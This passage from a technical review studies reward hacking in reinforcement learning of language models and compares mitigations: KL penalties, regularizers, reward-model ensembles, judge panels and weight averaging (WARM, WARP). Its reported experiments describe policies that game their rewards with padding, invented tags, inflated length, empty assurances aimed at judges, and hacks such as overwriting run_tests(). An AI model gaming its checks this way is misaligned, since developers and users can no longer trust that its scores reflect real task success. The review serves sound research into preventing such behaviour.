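The penalty made the biggest difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge, which solved 37.5% of the problems before training, 1.9% after training without a penalty and 55.5% after training with one. The judge was given the correct answers, but policies could still raise their scores without solving the problems. In the runs with the smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues saw responses full of unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The starting model would rarely write such text, so a KL penalty penalizes this kind of hack far more than it would a hack written in fluent, ordinary prose.

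The reward-model results also complicate Gao and colleagues' finding. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in all these runs, and the penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each model size, which may account for some of the difference. The same model supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses, so the win rate measures how well the responses satisfied that model's preferences rather than people's.

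With a rule-based check, the KL penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points and left the larger policy's accuracy almost unchanged. The penalty limited how much the policy could learn, and because the check was exact, there was less hacking for the penalty to prevent.

A KL penalty can also stabilize training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Stability is a separate benefit from resistance to hacking. The same project's model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and still received the reward for correct formatting. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the empty tags. A small penalty can also add to the benefit of combining several reward models.

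### Alternatives to the standard penalty

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but a small change in those probabilities can have large consequences. For a car on a cliff road, a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn could send it over the edge. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024 to instead penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations that the policy reaches. This matters for agents that act in an environment but makes little difference for a single written response, because the situation reached is just the text itself.

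An occupancy penalty based on KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues point out. *Correlated Proxies*, a later version of Laidlaw and colleagues' work, uses the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours responses that were originally very rare. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence but about 100,000 units of chi-squared divergence. For a score above one million, the KL divergence is smaller, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 100 million. A chi-squared penalty also makes rare correct solutions harder to learn.

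*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the policy near the reward model's training data instead of near the starting model. The reward model learns to score responses and to predict which tokens appear in its training data. If the policy chooses a token that those data don't support, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Supported tokens aren't penalized this way, however unlikely they were under the starting model.

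Dai and colleagues first checked that support was related to the proxy's accuracy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on about 76% of comparisons when responses contained only supported tokens, and about 58% when they contained unsupported tokens. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxies of three sizes. Its gold reward kept rising at divergences where the gold reward of policies trained with various KL penalties had already fallen.

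This method targets only one source of hacking. If the training data reward padding, padded answers will be well supported and the method will not discourage them. It also has trouble with prompts unlike any in the data, because they may have no supported response.

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace its reference model, initially the starting model, with the current policy. In theory, training to the optimum i times with penalty coefficient β should give the same policy as training once with β/i, but resets achieved higher gold rewards than any fixed penalty they tried. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of a policy with about one billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%, though they made no real difference to the strongest of the four models. The results evidently depend on the path training takes as well as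 on how far the final policy is from the starting model.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because long training between them guides the policy towards flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on reward. Gradient regularization guides the policy there directly by penalizing steep changes in reward. The idea is that hacks often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, such as a particular pattern of brackets that a judge scores highly by mistake. In their experiments, gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty with every source of reward, but the largest policy had only 3 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a reward can be wrong even where it is flat. Moya and colleagues give the extreme example of a verifier that accepts everything, for which the method would make no correction.

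### The penalty in RLVR

RLVR began with the same KL penalty as RLHF. Its dominant algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, originally included the penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for the penalty's coefficient, β, and describes β = 1 as far above the usual range.

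Many developers have since removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training recipe, argues that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary. The recipe avoids reward-model hacking by checking final answers with a fixed rule. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

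Memory limits can also lead developers to drop the penalty, because it requires a copy of the starting model to compare against. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because both models would not fit into the memory of the two processors available. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

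The change is not universal. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains an agent to retrieve evidence with β = 0.03. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses β = 0.001 on GSM8K. In separate experiments with small models trained from scratch, it found that GRPO's errors increased during training when reward was rare and there was no penalty. The penalty in those experiments limited movement from the policy that had generated the latest responses, so it steadied individual updates without tying the policy to a starting model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses no penalty on hard problems. On the rest, it uses a different form of KL divergence to keep the model's answers varied.

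Some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from how developers implement it. They have to estimate the divergence from samples, and one common method gives a biased estimate of how the policy should change to reduce that divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that unbiased methods consistently did better in training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a penalty weight of β = 0.1.

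The values of β still in use are too small to stop a hack that earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.04, the best policy in the worked example hacks practically every time. GRPO often weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between success and failure.

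Without a KL penalty, there is no longer a theoretical reason for hacks and correct answers to keep their original proportions. Every policy that always passes the verifier earns the same reward, whether it solves the problems or hacks, and the details of training determine which one emerges. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the accepted responses.

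That share fell to 2.5% on average when each problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all 64 problems had the same one. In the second case, the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared wrong answer gained about 60 percentage points on average. Because the problems share the model's parameters, a response that fails on most of them becomes less likely on all of them, and one that succeeds on most can become more likely on all. If large models behave similarly, hacks that work on every task, such as overwriting run_tests(), are the most likely to spread.

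## Do several reward models together resist hacking better than one?

Early stopping and KL penalties leave a reward model's errors in place, whereas an ensemble is meant to reduce them. Developers train several reward models, score each response with all of them and combine the scores into a single reward. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates should get ordinary scores from the rest.

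### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. A policy can still exploit it, because one very high score raises the mean even if every other model is right. The median ignores a single extreme score. The minimum is stricter, since a hack succeeds only if every model overrates it. Another rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R = mean − λ · variance

The variance measures how much the models' scores for the response differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

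The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Hack that fools one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Hack that fools every model | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

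Only the mean ranks the first hack above the good answer. All four rules rank the second hack highest.

The stricter rules can also hold back useful learning, because they lower the reward for good responses that the models disagree on. They need scores that are comparable across models, too. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so each model may add its own constant to every score for a prompt. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses, but the minimum could always come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to reward-model training that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

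### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Suppose that each of M reward models has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. One can split each error into a part that all the models share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific part by M. The error variance of the mean is therefore

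σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

| Correlation ρ | Variance left with five models | Variance left with unlimited models | Number of independent models that five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 80% | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand models would be worth only 1.25 independent ones.

Penalizing disagreement does not overcome this limit. Afrin and Shihab show that, once the models' constants match, the average variance of their scores for a response is σ²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M, which is exactly the part of the error that averaging already removes. With five models, this is 64% of σ² at a correlation of 0.2 and 16% at 0.8. The models disagree least when they share most of their error, so close agreement is no evidence that a score is right.

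Averaging several reward models can greatly reduce how much a search for high scores exploits their errors, provided those errors are not too strongly correlated. Suppose a developer picks the best of K responses by the models' mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant error shared by all responses to the prompt, this score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The bound assumes that large errors in the mean score are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. A single model choosing among 32 responses has the same bound as five such models choosing among about 15,000 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, or among about 62 if the correlation is 0.8.

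Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for policies trained to the optimum with a KL penalty. If the reward models' errors are independent and average out to zero, adding models brings the policy's gold reward closer to what training on the gold reward itself would achieve, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of models. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimum for the biased reward. The proof gives little information about small ensembles, because the gap also depends on a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about 5 billion.

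### Gains with simulated preferences

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion and their main reward models 44 million. They trained five reward models on the same preferences for 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial values of the layer that outputs the score. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the preferences because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

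The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, three ways of combining the reward models' scores (the mean, the minimum and the mean with a variance penalty) each raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Using the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the gold reward did not decline under the other two methods.

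Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where the reward scale's zero is set. With noisy labels, each ensemble's chosen response beat a single model's about 58% of the time. The advantage persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters each, nearly as many as the policy. Ensembles that averaged the scores won 72% of comparisons, and those that also penalized variance won 74%.

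Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong (β = 0.2), which substantially reduced the policy's gold reward. When Coste and colleagues extended training with noisy labels from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles with a small KL penalty remained stable.

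The models' disagreement during training helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some of the models overrated and others did not.

Choosing the most accurate of the five reward models would not have been a substitute for combining them. With clean labels, the model that fitted held-out preferences worst did not lead to overoptimization, while some that fitted better did. Ensembles of four models were noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth hardly helped.

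In the sample responses, combining reward models reduced repetition but didn't prevent factual errors. When asked about the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty gave more varied answers, but one put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles, both far too high. Combining five small reward models can't correct such an error when none of them can detect it.

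### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and tested whether reward models need to differ in more than their fine-tuning. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each run. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They grouped these into pretraining ensembles, whose five members each came from a different pretrained model, and fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members all came from the same one.

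The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in which new responses they chose. Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they shared pretraining and in 40% when they did not. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

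The table shows how often best-of-n responses beat the starting model's. The ensembles used the largest reward models, and a still larger one judged the responses. Best-of-n chose from 64 responses for Reddit summaries and 32 for the assistant task.

| Rule | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Assistant, pretraining ensemble | Assistant, fine-tuning ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
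| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Single reward models had win rates of 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. Every ensemble did better, and using members with different pretraining helped under every rule for combining their scores. Taking the mean worked best for these large models. With the smallest models, taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement worked slightly better on summaries, perhaps because small models make more errors of their own.

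Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point and exposed more hacking. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the gold reward for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 for a policy trained on a single model, from −0.46 to −1.31 for one trained on the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for one trained on the mean of a pretraining ensemble. With larger reward models, pretraining ensembles showed no such fall. But with the largest reward models, measured hacking was higher when the study used its second judge, a separate language model, than when it used the first. This would be expected if the first judge shared some of the ensembles' errors.

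### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific changes in the policies' responses, using the mean score from pretraining ensembles of medium-sized reward models. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data, but about 50% of the policies' responses. Some of the additional lists may have been useful, but raters had shown no preference for lists that would explain such a large increase.

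In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. A third task rewarded news summaries for containing only claims the article supported. The policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary has less that could be wrong. Ensembles did little better than single models in this task.

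Combining the reward models gave no real protection against these hacks. In the news task, every member of the ensemble led the policy to the same behaviour, and in the assistant task, three of the five members did so about as strongly as the ensemble.

A stricter rule would probably not have helped much. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty usefully for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can be wrong about responses far from their training data while estimating low uncertainty. Optimization moves the policy towards such responses, where all five models may overrate length in the same way and leave little disagreement to penalize.

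### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They disagree about whether the remaining hacking is serious, largely because they looked for it in different ways. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold reward, and when it stopped falling, they concluded that overoptimization had practically disappeared. But the gold reward can stay high while a hack shared by the ensemble's members spreads, either because other improvements offset the harm or because the gold model overrates the hack too. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the responses with the human data, a method that can reveal hacks no reward model penalizes.

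The source of the preferences also matters. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model labelled the preferences and scored the results, so any bias it passed on to the reward models would have counted as quality. They added errors by reversing labels at random, which doesn't consistently favour any feature, such as length. Human preferences can contain systematic patterns that all the reward models learn and exaggerate in the same way.

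Their main reward models were also very small, and a quarter of the labels in the noisy version were wrong. Models trained under these conditions probably have large individual errors, which is when an ensemble helps most. This may also be why the minimum and the variance penalty worked so well for them, while the mean was usually enough for Eisenstein and colleagues' larger models.

Coste and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence during training runs, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model.

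### How independent are different models?

Reward models from different developers can still share many of their errors. Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four reward models, two based on versions of DeBERTa, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. Measured against a held-out reward model, the four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because errors in the held-out model would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

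They also ran a test on school mathematics problems, which have exact answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems, and panels of up to five reward models were used to choose among them. On the 120 problems held for the final test, choosing by the mean score of all five models gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on earlier problems. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement, or weights based on the models' correlations each gave 10.8%. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear.

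Panels of five reward models chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, averaged over all possible panels (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The evidence was much clearer that panels overstated the quality of the chosen solution less. A perfect judge would have found a correct solution for about 37% of the problems, so even the best panels missed most of the possible gain. The solutions came from one weak model on one task, and the differences between panels could be larger with other models or tasks.

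Language models used as judges also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

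The panel did worse than its best member on two other sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge scored 95.5%. A developer would need correct answers to identify that judge in advance. Even when Kohli used those answers to weight the judges by accuracy, the vote barely improved.

Using judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguity in some of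 the sentence questions may explain part of the correlation, but the errors remained strongly correlated on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Training against a panel of judges

Kohli's judges evaluated fixed questions, but a policy in training can search for answers that fool the whole panel. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and fill its solutions with empty assurances that they were correct.

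They then averaged the reward over the policy and three other models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge extra influence. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the result is about 31%, compared with an ordinary mean of 75%. The policy nevertheless found patterns of false reasoning that most judges accepted.

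Giving a judge outside information worked better than adding more judges. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge and included the correct answer in 1% of its prompts, which prevented the collapse, though accuracy still fell slightly. When they included the answer in 10% of prompts, accuracy remained stable. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's result that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every judge.

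A stronger judge can also help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical and scientific questions, using one language model to judge each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the same answers. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

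The weaker judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of cases, for instance, the criterion had several required parts and the answer met only some of them. This suggests that a panel could share these weaknesses, though it does not prove that both judges would accept the same bad answer.

Even strong judges can make the same error if they share a rubric. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the starting model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so more judges with the same rubric would have repeated the error.

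### The cost of an ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models scores every response five times during training. Pretraining ensembles also take far more compute to build, because each member needs its own pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that need less compute. One attaches several output layers to a single shared model. The other fine-tunes several small sets of additional weights, and was more effective against hacking in an earlier comparison. In both designs the members share their pretraining, which made reward models' errors more alike in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one reduces the compute needed for scoring to that of a single model, but these models usually share their pretraining too.

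## Does averaging the weights of reward models help?

In *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed averaging the weights of several reward models to make one model. They hoped it would take less compute to run than a score ensemble, which combines the scores of separate models, and would also be harder to hack.

### How WARM merges reward models

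The method has four steps.

1. Take one pretrained language model, fine-tune it on examples of the task, and add a final layer that turns its internal features into a score.
2. Make M copies and train each on the same preference data. Vary the order of the examples, the learning rate and the dropout rate (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network).
3. Set each parameter of a new model to the mean of the M corresponding parameters.
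4. Use the new model's score as the reward.

The third step works, which is surprising because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Suppose two reward models, each with two internal units, both compute the score 2a − l, where a is a response's accuracy and l is its length. In the first model, unit 1 measures accuracy and has an output weight of 2, while unit 2 measures length and has an output weight of −1. In the second model, the units swap roles. After averaging, each unit measures (a + l)/2 and has an output weight of 0.5, so the merged model's score is (a + l)/2, which rewards length even though both original models penalize it.

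Averaging works for models with a property known as linear mode connectivity. Let φ1 and φ2 be the parameters of two models, and let λ be any number between 0 and 1. The property holds if

Accuracy((1 − λ)φ1 + λφ2) ≥ (1 − λ) · Accuracy(φ1) + λ · Accuracy(φ2)

If the two models are 75% and 77% accurate, for example, this property requires a model with the average of their weights to be at least 76% accurate. Researchers have observed the property in many fine-tuned networks, but no theorem guarantees it.

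Weight averaging requires reward models that share their pretraining. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained network only a little, so corresponding units keep similar roles and the models stay in the same region of good solutions. Networks trained from scratch don't end up in the same region, even when they start from the same random values.

Averaging also helps only if the models differ. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging two versions saved at different points in one training run helped less than averaging models from separate runs. To add variety, they started some reward models from earlier points in the fine-tuning in step 1. Starting too early would have made the reward models much less accurate.

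### How averaging weights differs from averaging scores

The clearest advantage of weight averaging is that the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, though merging six models still takes six training runs.

When the models' parameters are close together, the merged model's score is close to the mean of their scores, because small changes in parameters change a score almost proportionally. WARM then approximates a score ensemble with less compute and is just as vulnerable to errors the models share. On summaries unlike the training data, averaging weights and averaging scores were almost equally accurate, and both beat the individual models by less than one percentage point.

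Ramé and colleagues found a second advantage when they reversed 25% of the training labels. The merged model memorized less of the training data than a score ensemble did. It reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples, but it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

A simplified two-layer model shows how averaging reward models' parameters differs from averaging their scores. Suppose that each training run has a probability p of learning to use a particular feature of the text. With many models, averaging the scores makes the feature's effect on the reward proportional to p, while averaging the parameters makes it proportional to p². The effect is p² because it depends on two layers, and averaging the parameters shrinks the feature's contribution in both.

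| Share of runs that learn the feature | Relative weight after averaging scores | Relative weight after averaging parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Features that help a model memorize individual wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so parameter averaging suppresses them. But a bias towards long answers that every run learns keeps its full weight. The formula also implies that if only half the runs learn some subtle sign of real quality, parameter averaging reduces its weight to a quarter, which makes the shared bias relatively more important.

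### The summarization experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on Reddit summaries. A large language model, PaLM-L, labeled which summary in each pair was better. The researchers trained ten small reward models on these labels and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other policies. WARM averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten models (M = 2, 6 or 10). The main single-model baseline was the best of the ten.

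The two measures of quality were a control reward from a larger reward model with separate pretraining and direct comparisons of summaries by PaLM-L. The control reward agreed with PaLM-L's labels on 80.1% of the 92,000 comparisons. Neither measure is independent of the training labels.

In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the control reward rose at first and later collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Averaging two reward models gave a higher control reward than using one, and averaging six raised it further and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed the collapse again, but none of the resulting policies beat the best one trained with six in PaLM-L's comparisons, possibly because the four extra reward models were individually less accurate.

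The best policy trained with M = 6, saved after 3,500 steps, beat the starting model 99.8% of the time. It also won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. This second figure is WARM's best-known result. It shows that WARM can lead to a better policy, but because both policies come from fairly early in training, it doesn't show whether the policy would stay good with further training.

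Ramé and colleagues claim only that WARM delays the collapse, and they do not identify any run that was permanently free of it. If the control reward were still high at the end of a run, it might still collapse with more training, because adding models moved the collapse to a later step. A developer using WARM can therefore train for longer but still has to stop before the collapse.

WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, which let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell. A developer could keep WARM's extra resistance to hacking as a safety margin, or use up some of it by optimizing harder.

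Averaging two reward models' parameters produced clearly better policies than averaging their scores. But Ramé and colleagues tested score ensembles with only two members, because larger ones required too many computing resources, so their results don't show whether merging six models works better than averaging their scores.

A later test by other researchers gives WARM some support. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy on general instructions. With ordinary training, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. WARM reduced this decline, whereas five other remedies failed to prevent it. A method that rescales a single reward model's scores achieved the highest final win rate. The comparison covered only one pass through the data, so it is weak evidence about longer training.

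### The cost of shared pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues found that score ensembles benefited most from members with different pretraining, but WARM can't average the weights of such models. Even those ensembles failed to stop hacks that every member rewarded, and WARM's members are likely to share more errors.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too. Their test with reversed labels doesn't address this problem, because the errors were random, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

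A merged model also gives only one score, so a developer can no longer penalize disagreement between the reward models. This may matter little, since simply averaging the models' scores often worked about as well as penalizing disagreement.

A compromise would be to merge the reward models within each pretrained family and then average the merged models' scores. Three families with six reward models each would need three scores per response instead of eighteen. Ramé and colleagues did not test this combination, and its benefit would depend on how much the families' errors differ.

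### Merging experts within one reward model

*UMM-RM* copies some of a reward model's layers into eight "experts", which it trains within a single network. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training, the method averages the experts' parameters to recover an ordinary reward model. The always-active expert has a weight of 75%, and the others share the remaining 25% in proportions fitted to 1,000 preference pairs.

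The experiments used policies with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged experts, it reached a higher peak and still fell afterward, but by less. In the main comparison, the merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold rewards than WARM or score ensembles. WARM had only three members in this test, compared with six in its best result.

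GPT-4.1 Nano compared the final responses. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 36.4% of its comparisons with the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, lost 21.3% and tied the rest. It won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against a policy trained on the mean score of an ensemble of four reward models. The policy trained with the four-expert version lost to the ensemble's policy more often than it won. The merged model took about two hours to train, compared with four for the ensemble, and scored responses about four times as fast.

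Merging did not always improve resistance to hacking. With six active experts, gold reward peaked higher with the merged model but then declined, while with the unmerged model it generally kept rising. The result depended heavily on the weight of the always-active expert. When *UMM-RM* reduced that weight from 75% to 10%, proxy reward rose late in training while gold reward fell. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

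### Averaging policies

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of policies rather than reward models, and does so in three ways. During training, the KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters instead of from the fixed starting model. Next, the method merges several separately trained policies. Finally, it moves the merged policy back towards the starting model, keeping 30% of the change, and starts another round from the result.

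WARP's second step uses spherical interpolation to average the changes that two training runs make to the parameters. These changes point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their ordinary mean is only about 71% as long as either change, whereas spherical interpolation preserves the length. It achieved higher rewards than ordinary averaging but moved the policy slightly further from its starting point.

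A Gemma policy with about seven billion parameters earned more reward at a given KL divergence when trained with WARP than with standard training. This is weak evidence about hacking, because the reward was measured with the same reward model used in training. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to use as a control. They acknowledge that a policy can hack the reward model if it moves far from the starting model.

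Their other tests suggest that quality did improve. In side-by-side comparisons with the open model Mixtral, a slight preference counted as half a point and an ordinary preference as one. A single policy trained with the moving average scored 0.07, and WARP scored 0.18 after three rounds. Two more rounds brought no gain. WARP also solved 66.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 55.6% for an existing Gemma release. That release was trained differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Ramé and colleagues present WARP as a better way to optimize a policy and say that it leaves other problems with RLHF unsolved.

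### Verifiable rewards and agents

None of these experiments measured hacking in RLVR or in agent tasks. WARM can't be applied directly to most verifiers, because a unit test or a known answer has no learned parameters to average. It could help if a learned reward model supplied part of the reward, but a policy that can overwrite its tests could still do so.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used improved versions of WARM and WARP in the final training of its Gemma 3 models. Averaged reward models supplied scores based on human feedback, while other rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The use of weight averaging in Gemma 3 shows that it is practical at scale, but not how much reward hacking it prevented.

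Policy averaging is easier to combine with RLVR because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning keep their skills well when merged. With one merging method, instruction-following performance fell by 28.7% for models trained on worked examples but by only 0.3% for models trained with GRPO. The study did not measure reward hacking. If merging preserves what a policy learned through reinforcement learning, it may preserve hacks just as well, especially those that every merged policy has learned.

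## Can a reward be limited to the range where it can be trusted?

Ensembles and weight averaging are meant to make the reward more accurate. Developers can also treat the reward as unreliable in places and try to avoid rewarding the policy for gains that are probably false. They can set a target for each reward and stop optimizing that reward once the policy reaches it, or flatten the reward so that very high scores earn little extra. If they already know that a feature such as length misleads the reward model, they can remove its effect from the score.

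### Proxy points

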